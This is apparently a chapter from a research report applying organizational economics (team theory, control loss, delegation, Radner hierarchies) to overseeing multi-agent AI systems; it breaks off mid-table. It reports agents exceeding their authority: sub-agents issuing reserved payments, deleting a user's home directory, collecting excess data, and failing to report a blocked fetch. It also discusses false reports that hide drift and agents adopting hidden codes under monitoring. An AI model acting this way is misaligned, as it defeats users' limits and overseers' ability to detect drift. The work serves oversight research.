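A technical chapter may simply have a technical subject, which makes drift hard for the overseer to detect. The detection score measures how detectable the drift is. It equals the shift that drift causes in what the overseer sees, divided by the standard deviation of the ordinary noise in it. If the overseer sees only a₁, the shift is b and the standard deviation is 1/2, so the score is 2b.

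For example, when b = 0.5, the score is 1. If the noise is normally distributed and the overseer raises the alarm whenever a₁ exceeds 0.25, halfway between the two averages, the overseer will miss the drift 31% of the time and wrongly accuse a sound agent at the same rate. Cutting both error rates to 5% requires a score of about 3.3, which the overseer could reach by averaging 11 independent chapters if the drift stayed the same across chapters.

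An overseer who knows both ideal levels has a much easier job. Subtracting the level a loyal agent would have chosen from the level the agent chose leaves exactly b, however small b is.

When drift is small, an overseer learns less from results than from decisions. If θ₁ and θ₂ are normally distributed, an overseer who sees only the team's loss L gets a score of about 1.8b². When b is 0.1, that is about 0.02, compared with 0.2 from looking at a₁. The loyal choice was already the best one available, so a small step away from it does little damage. An organization that judges its agents only by results may therefore take a long time to notice a slight but persistent drift.

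The messages between the agents also affect the score, even if the overseer never reads them.

| Messages between the agents | Expected loss | Score from a₁ alone | Score from a₁ and a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2b | 2b |
| Agent 1 tells agent 2 | 5/6 | 1.5b | 1.8b |
| Both tell each other | 2/3 | 1.3b | 2.2b |

Better communication inside a team can help or hurt detection, depending on what the overseer sees. When the agents talk, a₁ responds more strongly to θ₁ and may also depend on θ₂. This adds legitimate variation to a₁, which makes the drift harder for an overseer outside the conversation to spot from a₁ alone. But the conversation also makes the two chapters more closely related, so an overseer who sees both can use one to judge the other. This method becomes more useful when an organization has several similar units.

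### False reports

The obvious way for the overseer to learn θ₁ is from agent 1. Suppose the agents exchange no messages and agent 1 reports θ₁ + 2b to the overseer instead of θ₁. Its chapter is then exactly what a loyal agent would write given the reported figure. The only remaining sign of misalignment is a shift of 2b in reports that normally have a standard deviation of 1. The score is 2b again, so the report adds nothing to what the overseer could learn from the chapter alone.

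A false report can also spread the drift. If the agents do exchange messages, agent 1 can hide a drift of b by overstating its ideal level by 1.5b. Agent 2 believes the figure and makes its own chapter more technical by b/2 to match.

Agent 1 may sincerely report the wrong level if it has drifted without noticing. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) gives a reason to expect false statements even from agents that don't plan to deceive. In its trading simulations, agents made factual claims to their counterparties without checking them, and giving them tools to check was not enough to fix this. More capable models were no better in this respect. Trading partners have conflicting interests, though, so members of one organization may be more careful with one another.

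Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, distinguishes two problems that can arise when members' aims differ: hidden information, where the centre cannot see what an agent knows, and hidden action, where it cannot see what the agent does. The drifted writer is an example of the first, because the overseer can see the chapter but not θ₁. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, points out that to reward only correct decisions, an organization's head would have to know both the decisions employees made and the decisions they should have made. Groves considered this unreasonable to expect in a complex organization, especially when the head's own information comes from the employees.

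Groves's solution was a payment rule that rewards truthful reports. In Maskin's version, each agent receives a payment equal to the gains of all the others, calculated from their reports. Its own gain plus this payment equals the gain of the whole group, so it does best by reporting truthfully whatever the others report. The head needs no extra information. A developer could presumably use such a rule to set the reward when training AI agents. But the rule works only on an agent that pursues the reward, and a drifted agent may be pursuing something else. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing false reports than to catching an agent whose goal has already changed.

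### What an efficient design leaves out

Suppose that sending each message in the example lowers the team's payoff by 0.2. Loyal agents should then send none, because each message raises the payoff by only 1/6. Sending none is best for the team's output, but then only agent 1 ever receives θ₁, and an overseer who must judge from the chapter alone gets a score of 2b. If the agents had sent honest messages and kept copies, the overseer could have determined the drift exactly.

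The conflict is sharper if the team does not mind jumps between chapters. Without the last term in the formula, each agent should write at its own ideal level. Knowing the other's level would not change what it writes, so the messages have no value to the team, and the team should drop them if sending them uses any resources. The messages would still reveal the drift completely to an overseer.

A designer who assumes that members are loyal will remove messages that do not improve decisions, some of which might have revealed drift. This is an inference from team theory, which assumes there is no drift and so does not count this loss. The designer could add an overseer's ability to detect drift to the payoff, but would first have to think of doing so.

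The classic paper *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) models a resource manager who divides a scarce input among many enterprises. Each enterprise manager knows two facts about local production, one about the usefulness of the input and one about a local decision, such as the choice of technique. Instead of reporting both facts, each enterprise manager can state how much of the input the enterprise would demand at an announced price. Groves and Radner prove that, for quadratic production functions, this single number supports decisions as good as a full report would, so the full report adds no value.

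However, many different local conditions lead to the same demand, so someone who later asks whether the manager chose the right technique for the conditions cannot recover them from that number. Groves and Radner explicitly leave aside what would induce managers to report accurately, and they invite readers to picture each manager as a computer to be programmed. That picture fits AI agents fairly well, except that developers cannot be sure their programming has worked.

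Experiments with language models point to the same temptation. When Park and colleagues raised the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens, GPT-5.5's success rate on two sets of legal problems rose from 55.3% to 78.6%, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain. A cost-conscious developer would stop at 128, although an overseer might have found something useful in the longer messages. The advice against duplicate messages has a similar drawback, because an overseer with two separate accounts of the same fact can notice if they disagree.

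### A similar dispute in accounting

Accountants have argued about a closely related problem. Investors use company accounts to decide what to buy, and owners use them to hold managers responsible for their actions, a use accountants call stewardship. In 2010, two bodies that set accounting standards, the IASB and the FASB, declined to treat stewardship as a separate objective, although about 86% of respondents to their consultation had opposed the plan.

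Miller and Oldroyd, in *An Economics Perspective on Financial Reporting Objectives*, argue that information for a decision has to be relevant and arrive in time, while information for judging a manager has to be verifiable but can arrive afterwards. It still influences the manager's behaviour, because the manager expects to be judged. By the same reasoning, a record that no agent needs during a task may be worth keeping for the overseer, if someone other than its author can check it.

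The standard-setters reply that the same information often serves both purposes. *Soft Information and the Stewardship Value of Accounting Disclosure* (Heinle and Hofmann, 2009) cites empirical work on each side, as well as theoretical work in which the two purposes can conflict, including *Accounting for Stewardship* (Gjesdal, 1981). In the paper's own model, they conflict because investors combine the available signals into a share price in the way that best predicts the firm's value, but a different combination would be best for rewarding a manager's effort. If the owners pay the manager according to the share price, publishing more information can make the price a worse measure of effort, and the owners may end up worse off.

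This literature comes close to stating the argument about efficient messages, but it concerns the pay of human managers, and applying it to messages from AI agents that may have drifted is a further step. Still, the literature shows that the conflict also arises outside the manual example.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives a related result for AI agents that send short, honest reports to a coordinator. If the reports leave the answer open, the coordinator can go back to the original records. Suppose two providers each have one free slot, numbered from 00 to 99, and the coordinator must find out whether the slots match. If both agents report the first digit, the coordinator may need ten further checks. If one reports the first digit and the other the second, only one slot can be common to both, and two checks are enough.

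The reports are equally long and accurate in both cases, but leave very different amounts of work for later. Ao and colleagues also prove that reports designed to settle as many cases as possible immediately can leave an arbitrarily large amount of work for the remaining cases. Their coordinator is trying to complete a plan and has no reason to suspect anyone. But an overseer looking for drift would also have to go back to the records, and would probably face the same problem.

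### When good work and detection need the same messages

In the manual example, the conflict does not arise if messages cost less than 1/6 each. Loyal agents will then send their ideal levels anyway, and if the messages are honest, an overseer who reads them will see the drift with no further loss to the team.

Some tasks can be done well only if agents report their evidence. In one experiment in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. In the simplest version of the problem, each agent knows only a connector type, which is equally likely to be either of two types. If each reports the probability that the connectors match, both correctly answer 50%, whichever type they have seen. These reports don't help with the decision. They don't help an overseer either, because an agent that had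 never opened the order would give the same answer. Reporting the actual connector types solves both problems. On the full task, decisions based on the agents' probability reports were right in 44 of 60 cases, and those based on the underlying facts were right in all 60.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning. A model's written reasoning does not always match what the model then does, but for some tasks the model cannot reach the answer without writing out certain content, so a monitor can expect to find that content there.

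A simple rule can also make some drift visible without any message. Arrow describes managers who each hold a different resource and must contribute equal amounts to a joint product, without knowing how much the others have. The best rule is to contribute everything up to a fixed limit and put the rest to another use. An overseer who knows the limit can see that a manager who contributes more has broken the rule. A manager who contributes less may have drifted, or may have had less than the limit to give.

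Training agents to make good decisions can lead more of them to speak. Park and colleagues trained agents on financial problems with a reward that depended only on the final decision. In a test with teams of four, the share of runs in which every member spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%. Team theory would predict this, because the reward did not penalize messages. If developers penalized agents for each token, training might make them say less.

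The conflict seems most likely, then, when a decision needs only a small part of what an agent knows and someone is trying to limit communication. It may be milder in AI organizations than in human ones, because a developer can keep a message out of the other agents' contexts and still store it for the overseer. In the manual example, agent 1 could write θ₁ to a log that agent 2 never reads. But this helps only if the agent records the fact correctly.

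### Why a summary cannot improve on the report

Most overseers of large organizations read summaries, and a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 sets a limit on what they can learn from them. One source of information about an unknown state is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, by leaving things out or adding random errors. Blackwell proved that one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

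A summary that an agent writes from a report alone is a garbling of the report. Deciding whether an organization has drifted is a decision problem, so the summary can never support better detection than the report itself. An overseer who has the report could always write the summary and decide from that alone. In the manual example, a true report of θ₁ and a₁ reveals the drift without error. If a summary gives only a₁ and b is 0.5, the overseer's error rates return to 31%.

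Because the condition is "if and only if", when neither of two sources is a garbling of the other, some decision problem favours the first and another favours the second. Two summaries of one report may be related in this way, and the one that is more useful to the orchestrator may be less useful to the overseer. Varaiya recommends studying when one information structure is better than another for a team, whatever the payoff, but expects most of the results for single decision-makers to be hard to extend.

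The theorem does not apply if the summarizer knows something not in the report. For example, an agent that runs the code before summarizing a colleague's account of it may produce a summary more useful than the account. The theorem also assumes a reader who makes the best use of everything it is given. Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, and it looked up the right answer in 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it had more room to reason, or when another agent sent it only the relevant entry.

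Excess material can also make a team's decisions worse. In one of the experiments by Park and colleagues, on tax problems, one member held nearly all the necessary facts, and the members that held none had only background documents. The team reached the right decision in 21.2% of cases. When the experimenters deleted the messages from the members without necessary facts and changed nothing else, the figure rose to 68.9%. Excess material might also distract an overseer that is a language model, so a summary may help it even though the summary contains less than the full report. It is safer to let the overseer read the summary first and keep the full report available.

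Blackwell's comparison also treats the report as fixed, but an agent may write differently if it expects an overseer to read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring can push agents towards hidden codes when the overseer's constraints conflict with their objectives. The overseer would then have the full report, but it would no longer contain the evidence.

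## Instructions going down: control loss and delegation

Organizations send summaries downwards as well as upwards. When an orchestrator delegates part of its task to a sub-agent, it summarizes the instruction it received. If the sub-agent delegates part of that work, it summarizes that summary. The sub-agent often has little other information about the task. *MS-Eval* (2026) explains that in common coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, each sub-agent works in an isolated context window with a specialized prompt and a restricted set of tools.

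### Williamson's model of control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, asked what stops firms from growing indefinitely. His answer was that the top loses control as instructions and information pass through more layers. In the model, each subordinate carries out a fraction α of the superior's intentions, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is the same at every handover, the fraction of the top's intention that survives k handovers is

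A = αᵏ

The rest, 1 − αᵏ, is the control loss. Williamson expected this loss even where subordinates share their superiors' objectives, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) make clear when they restate the model in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*.

The number of handovers depends on the span of control. Suppose that 1,000 agents do the work at the bottom and α is 0.9. With a span of 10, the top agent instructs 10 others, they instruct 100, and those instruct the 1,000. That takes three handovers, and 0.9³, or 73%, of the intention survives. With a span of 4, four handovers reach only 256 agents, so the organization needs a fifth, and 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the intention survives. It also needs about three times as many managers. A manager with four subordinates can brief each one more carefully, which may raise α, but α would have to rise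 from 0.90 to about 0.94 to match the result with a span of 10.

In the Fermat run that Martin describes, instructions nominally passed through one handover, from the lead to its 999 helpers. With that many helpers, the lead can give each one very little attention, which may lower α.

Control loss limits the size of a firm because every new layer lowers the output of every worker. Suppose a worker who carried out the intentions of the top perfectly would produce 100 a day, and each worker costs 60 a day, including a share of the managers' pay. With a span of 10 and α at 0.9, a firm with four handovers has 10,000 workers who each produce about 66, and it earns roughly 56,000 a day. With a fifth handover, it would have 100,000 workers who each produce about 59, which is less than they cost.

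*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of AI agents. If each handover loses 3% of the principal's intent (an illustrative figure, not a measured one), five handovers lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%.

An overseer who checks handovers one at a time can easily miss the accumulated loss. If each instruction agrees 90% with the one above it, and that level of agreement is normal, no single handover will look unusual. Yet after five handovers, the agents at the bottom may be carrying out only 59% of what the principal wanted. The agents passing the instruction on may not notice either. Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people reproduced a story or a drawing from the previous person's version. After 18 people had redrawn an owl, it was recognizably a cat. Bartlett noted that participants could be quite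 satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

The detection score shows how much an end-to-end comparison helps. Suppose the fidelity of a handover normally averages 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and drift lowers the average to 0.87 throughout the organization. Checking one handover then gives a score of 0.6. Comparing the bottom of a chain of three handovers with the top gives a score of about 1.0, because the three shifts add up while the independent noise partly cancels. An overseer could do equally well by combining the results of the three checks, but not by passing or failing each handover on its own.

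### Errors that cancel and omissions that accumulate

A single α does not distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Suppose each agent misreads its instruction by a random amount with standard deviation σ, plus an error b that is the same for every agent. After three handovers with a span of 10, the random part of one worker's error has a standard deviation of 1.7σ. Averaged over all 1,000 workers, it shrinks to about σ/3, because misreadings in different branches largely cancel. The shared error adds up to 3b for each worker, and averaging does not reduce it.

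*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives related results for chains in which no new evidence enters. When agents pass on a number, the mean squared error grows in proportion to the chain's length. When they pass on a yes-or-no vote, its bias towards the right answer shrinks by a constant factor at each step, as in Williamson's formula.

There is evidence that agents' omissions are systematic, meaning that agents tend to leave out the same kind of thing. Many tools use compaction, which replaces an agent's nearly full context with a summary so that the agent can continue. This is in effect a handover from the agent to itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. Yet on standard tasks,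 forcing compaction barely changed the scores of the models with the longest context windows. An overseer who checked only whether the product met its specification would see little sign that the agent had lost its prohibitions.

Shen and colleagues' consultancies lost their ethical constraints in a similar way. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that models also added unsupported information to the search queries they delegated. Someone who reads only the delegated query can question an odd addition, but has to know the original request to notice an omission.

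### Control over time and routes around a layer

Williamson treated α as constant over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn let it change in a simulation of one boss and one worker. The boss's orders and questions to the worker are only as good as her current picture of the situation. Noise distorts both her questions and the worker's answers, which she uses to form her next picture. Within 100 rounds of decisions, control collapsed suddenly and at unpredictable times in eight of ten runs. It collapsed in the other two when the simulation ran longer. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn conjecture that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment.

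The simulation is weak evidence for such a strong claim. In an earlier version, answer quality fell in proportion to question quality, and control fluctuated without collapsing. Control collapsed only after the modellers made distortion grow faster than proportionally, a change they justified with experiments on memory. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing. Still, an orchestrator that misunderstands a project could well ask its sub-agents the wrong questions and get answers that confirm its misunderstanding. Unlike the simulated boss, it can reread the original instruction and the logs, if someone has kept them.

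Other economists doubted that control loss limits firm size at all. Calvo and Wellisz argued that whether it does depends on how firms supervise their employees, and Marris and Mueller argued that effective monitoring could stop errors from growing along the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject Marris and Mueller's argument, saying that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. This objection holds only if subordinates see nothing but the copy, since those who can consult the original need not repeat the copy's errors.

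Some firms shorten the chain by adding a dual hierarchy, which is a second line of command. If it lets an instruction skip one of three handovers, the share of the instruction that survives at α = 0.9 rises from 73% to 81%. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated such arrangements in organizations of 3 to 11 levels. It recommends dual hierarchies for small organizations and those with high staff turnover, and mentoring for large ones with low turnover. Sub-agents that exist for one task are an extreme case of turnover, so by analogy a second line of command should suit them better than mentoring. The simulations also suggest that control has to be high at every level when units depend on one another's work.

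### Who really decides

Instructions always leave some decisions open, and the member with the right to make those decisions may not be the one who makes them. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority." In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn what the available projects would yield. A superior who learns this picks the best project, but one who doesn't will usually accept the subordinate's proposal, because picking blindly could be disastrous and their interests partly overlap.

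Overload therefore shifts real authority downwards without changing anyone's formal rights. Let E be the chance that the superior manages to examine a proposal, and let c be the value to the superior of the subordinate's favourite project, as a share of the best one's value. If the subordinate is always well informed, the superior receives on average

E + (1 − E) · c

A superior who can examine half of the proposals gets 0.95 when c is 0.9, and 0.80 if the subordinate drifts and c falls to 0.6. A superior who can examine only a tenth gets 0.91 before the drift and 0.64 after it. The log looks much the same in both cases, since it shows the superior approving proposals. To learn who decided, an overseer has to find out what the superior examined before approving.

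This mechanism should carry over to AI organizations, because an orchestrator's context window limits what it can examine. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a research system whose main agent is supposed to make the core judgements itself, because it is the only agent with a view of all the subtasks. But it sees only reports on those subtasks, so it has formal authority over findings whose basis it has not seen. Aghion and Tirole also argue that giving subordinates formal authority encourages them to gather information. That argument is harder to apply to AI organizations, since it relies on what subordinates hope to gain from the decision.

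Orchestrators do not always approve work they cannot examine. In *Lost in Delegation*, they trusted a sub-agent's research less even when their instructions described the sub-agent as a specialist in factual questions. One sub-agent could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. It did not report the failure, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way.

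### When to delegate to a biased agent

A superior who knows that a subordinate is better informed but biased can either delegate the decision or ask for the facts and then decide. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that delegating is often better, because a biased subordinate will distort the facts when reporting them.

Suppose the right budget for a task is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the subordinate knows it, and the subordinate always wants 0.1 more. The superior's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen budget and the right one. Delegating gives a loss of 0.01, while choosing 0.5 without asking gives an average loss of 0.083. If the superior asks, the subordinate has a reason to exaggerate and the superior has a reason to discount the answer. The most the subordinate can credibly report is whether the right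 budget is below or above 0.3, which gives an expected loss of 0.031. In this example, delegation is best as long as the subordinate's bias, here 0.1, is no more than about 0.29. Beyond that, the superior should decide alone.

Delegation may be the best choice for the work and still leave the drift hard to detect. The right budget varies with a standard deviation of 0.29, so an overseer who sees only the chosen budgets has a detection score of about 0.35. Dessein's subordinate also anticipates how the superior will react, whereas an agent that has drifted without noticing may simply answer the question. If the agent still perceives the right budget and reports it, asking causes no loss and is better than delegating. If the drift has distorted its perception too, its report will be 0.1 too high, and asking is no better than delegating.

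In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) object that both of these classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. In their framework, the principal is uncertain about the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach (the problems and options open to it). They prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned. Roughly, if the principal learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, it would have to agree with the agent's preference between any two actions, because any disagreement would matter in some decision.

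Delegating one kind of decision is much less demanding, and each case has to be worked out. In one of their examples, Alice may open a box containing −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she decides herself, she always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain, but values every outcome either 4 too high or 3 too low. Across the 12 equally likely cases, Alice would gain about 1.92 on average by letting Bob choose, so his better information does not quite make up for his misalignment.

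In another example, Bob has the same values and beliefs as Alice but can also access two extra boxes, both favourable. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice gains 0.67 on average alone and 1.9 through Bob, so she could pay him up to about 1.2 and still do better. Herrmann and colleagues add that access to more boxes can make the outcome much worse if the extra ones include worse options. For an AI organization, this suggests judging delegation by type of task, with particular attention to the tools each sub-agent has.

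### Drift across handovers

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports the experiments closest to Williamson's chain of copies. In each of 56 small games with hidden rules, eight agents played one after another. Each agent played one life and left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough for a well-written note to state all the rules. All six models tested learned less in these chains than when one agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. For most models, the chain learned about as much as the single agent had after four lives.

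When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so in 89% of cases, close to the 0.9 in the worked example. The share of correct rules rose to about half and stayed there, instead of decaying towards zero as Williamson's formula would predict, because each agent could also discover rules by playing. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next in 14% of cases. Agents may have no similar way to recover a principal's lost instructions. For example, an agent is unlikely to discover through its work alone that the user wanted to approve every payment.

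*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions of that sort directly. Each of its 600 office tasks combined required work with actions the user had reserved, such as preparing a batch of payments but not issuing any before approval. The agents had the tools for both, and nobody attacked or misled them, so any violation came from their own work. The table gives averages over five models.

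| Structure | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Networks of peers | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchy, one level | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

The records of the handovers show losses concentrated at the first handover, rather than compounding with depth as the result above might suggest. In chains of three handovers, Xu and colleagues found that 71.9% of the losses occurred at the first, compared with about 37% expected under a constant α of 0.9. Deeper hierarchies did not lose the user's constraint more often. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra layers mainly gave agents more opportunities to act on a loss that had already happened. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more tool calls, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth.

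An overseer with time for one check should therefore compare the orchestrator's first set of briefs with the user's request. If those briefs omit one of the user's constraints, every later handover may still match the brief it came from, and checks lower down will find nothing wrong.

The first briefs can also reveal trouble before it does harm. When GPT-5.6 Sol led a team, it often dropped or weakened the constraint, but hierarchies whose workers also ran on Sol took unauthorized actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Xu and colleagues gave the same lead cheaper workers running on GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate rose to 24.9%, compared with about 9% for all-Nano teams. Tests of Sol alone would not have predicted this. A similar failure occurred in a real deployment in July 2026, when a user asked an agent running on Sol to clean up one project directory and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home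 directory.

Lost constraints do not explain every violation. In three-level hierarchies running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents took unauthorized actions in 23.0% of tasks, but the language model that judged the handovers found the constraint weakened or missing in only 1.0%. Compared with human raters, the judge missed about one loss in six, which is far too few to explain the difference. Most of the agents that took unauthorized actions therefore seem to have received the constraint and violated it.

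In *Inherited Goal Drift*, some models adopted a weaker agent's drift even though the original goal of maximizing profit was still in their system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. Each model took over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps. Over the next 10 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

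In a related test, the agents had to pursue low emissions and then switch to profit. Several models that took over from GPT-4o-mini invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings. An overseer who reviewed only their new purchases would have found nothing wrong. The effect of an inherited record varied greatly with the setting. A second environment, in which agents ranked emergency patients, gave only preliminary results.

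### Drift within one long task

Agents can depart from their instructions without any handover. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that offered a tempting but unnecessary shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background. The models that completed the most tasks exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting too much data early on.

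These rates are far above the 0.4% for single agents in *MasDrift*, partly because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if agents overreached in at least two of eight trial runs. The rates therefore do not estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use. Many of the boundaries also came from professional norms, whereas in *MasDrift* the user stated them. Stating a boundary probably helps a great deal, though the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

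Agents can drift in a consistent direction over a long task. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values. Agents readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy but resisted pressure to give up those values. Violations tended to increase as a task went on, so a check at the start would have missed many of them. Copies of one model are likely to drift in the same direction.

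Much of this work builds on the trading simulation in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). Each agent had a goal of either high profits or low emissions and received emails and news articles promoting the other. The drift score was the share of the budget invested in line with the goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal.

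Drift fell significantly for every model when Arike and colleagues added to the instructions that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. With this wording, the best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. All four models are now old, but wording can still matter for newer ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt spelled out that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to be used for that goal.

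### Giving every agent the original instruction

If every agent could read the principal's own words and understood 90% of them, the organization would keep 90% of the intention no matter how many layers it had. Copying the words is cheap, since at Fable 5.2's prices 1,000 agents could each read a 1,000-token instruction once for $8 in total.

When one agent delegates to another, software should probably copy the instructions across. In a representative run in *Harness as a Language* (2026), a system that automatically passed on the history preserved all of it through 65 successive delegations. In a comparison system, each agent had to copy the user's prompt to the next, and in nearly every run the agents eventually stopped maintaining their history.

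Repeating an instruction makes an agent less likely to break it, but doesn't eliminate the risk. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested an agent that was told to clean up an inbox but not to delete emails without approval. The agent broke this rule in none of 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary, and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule. When the user's next message restated the rule, the agent still broke it in 13 sessions.

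*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift, which may explain the mixed result. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts, and the obvious fix is to supply it again. In binding drift, the goal is present but the agent no longer connects it with the thing it concerns. For example, an agent might have the rule about deletions in its context but not apply it to the message it is about to delete. Repeating the goal may do little on its own for that agent, or for the agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* that had the right goal in their prompt throughout.

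The original instruction cannot replace a good brief either. In *SearchSwarm*, sub-agents that received only a simple task instruction tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts the main agent had already confirmed. A brief has to convey what the organization has learned so far, and Liu's experiments suggest writing it from the full record instead of from the previous brief. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, its chains scored 1.65 out of 5. When the writer of each note could read the records of all earlier lives, the score rose to 3.47 with the same 300-character limit. Asking writers to revise the old note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

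A stronger measure is to compare each action with the original instruction before the action takes effect. Xu and colleagues tested a separate component that drew up rules from the user's request and checked every tool call against them. It reduced unauthorized actions with every combination of models, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks by 1.6 percentage points overall. When the component asked for confirmation, software in the test always approved the request automatically, so a person who refused some requests could have stopped more unauthorized actions.

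They also tested a version in which the rules travelled down the chain and each agent could narrow them but never widen them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this principle authority attenuation and recommends it as a known remedy for losses along a chain. This version eliminated unauthorized actions, but agents narrowed the rules too far when they could not foresee what later work would require. With one combination of models, the system blocked more than half of the required tool calls that agents attempted.

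Checking against the original request therefore seems the better design, at least for explicit prohibitions like those in *MasDrift*. It can stop an agent from issuing a payment that the user reserved, but not from spending the whole project perfecting a literature review using only permitted tools.

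## Reports going up: hierarchies as information processors

An orchestrator that sends one instruction to a hundred sub-agents gets back a hundred different reports. It has to read them all or have other agents combine them first. Economists have studied how to arrange this work so that an answer reaches the top quickly. The arrangement also affects how much evidence of drift reaches an overseer there.

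### Radner's model

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity. As Cukrowski (1995) describes in *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm*, each manager has an inbox of unlimited size and keeps a running total. In each cycle, the manager takes one item from the inbox, either a raw figure or another manager's total, and adds it to the running total. Sending a total takes no time, but adding it uses one of the recipient's cycles. A network is efficient if using fewer managers would lengthen the delay and shortening the delay would require more managers.

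In Radner's example, eight managers add up 40 figures. One manager working alone would need 40 cycles. With eight, each reads five figures in the first five cycles. In the sixth cycle, four of them each add the total of one of the other four, who have then finished. Two managers combine the remaining four totals in the seventh cycle, and one manager adds the last two together in the eighth. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the general formula for N items and P managers, when P is a power of two and divides N:

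D = N/P + log₂ P

Here D is 40/8 + log₂ 8 = 5 + 3, or 8 cycles.

The manager at the top receives three reports, covering 5, 10 and 20 figures. The first comes straight from a manager at the bottom who has read only raw figures. This skip-level reporting makes the network fast because nobody waits for others before starting. In an ordinary pyramid of seven managers, four read ten figures each while the three above them wait, and the whole job takes 14 cycles. With seven managers directly under one boss, it takes 12, because the boss has to read seven reports one after another.

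Adding managers shortens the delay only up to a point. Twelve managers could add the 40 figures in 7 cycles, but no number of managers could do it in 6. Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, note that the minimum delay grows with the logarithm of the number of items. For 1,000 reports, the minimum is 11 cycles.

Schulte and Grüner asked whether the fast network makes worse decisions when managers make mistakes. In their version, managers compare projects in pairs to find the best one. If each comparison is right 90% of the time, the eight-manager fast network picks the best of 40 projects in about 55% of cases, and the pyramid in about 48%. They proved that the fast network also beats the pyramid and the flat hierarchy for other sizes and error rates.

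The model covers operations such as adding or finding a maximum, where the answer is the same however managers group the items. When managers summarize text, the grouping can affect the result. If two agents each make half of a suspicious purchase and report to different managers, each manager may reasonably leave out a small, ordinary-looking transaction, and then nobody higher up can put the halves together.

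AI agents also have different limits from Radner's managers. They read a long report in seconds, but their context windows are limited, and time can still matter. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a chief executive with up to eight specialists, under a time limit and with one reward for the whole organization. During training, the share of team leads among the agents hired for software projects rose from about 1% to 11%, and the leads became their teams' information hubs. This resembles what the theory predicts, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of the time limit.

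### Steady streams and old news

Radner's example has a single batch of numbers. If new batches keep arriving, an organization may care more about how many it can handle than about how quickly it finishes each one. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) compares three ways of adding up batches of four items. All figures in the table are in cycles.

| Network | Delay | Total working time | Time between batches |
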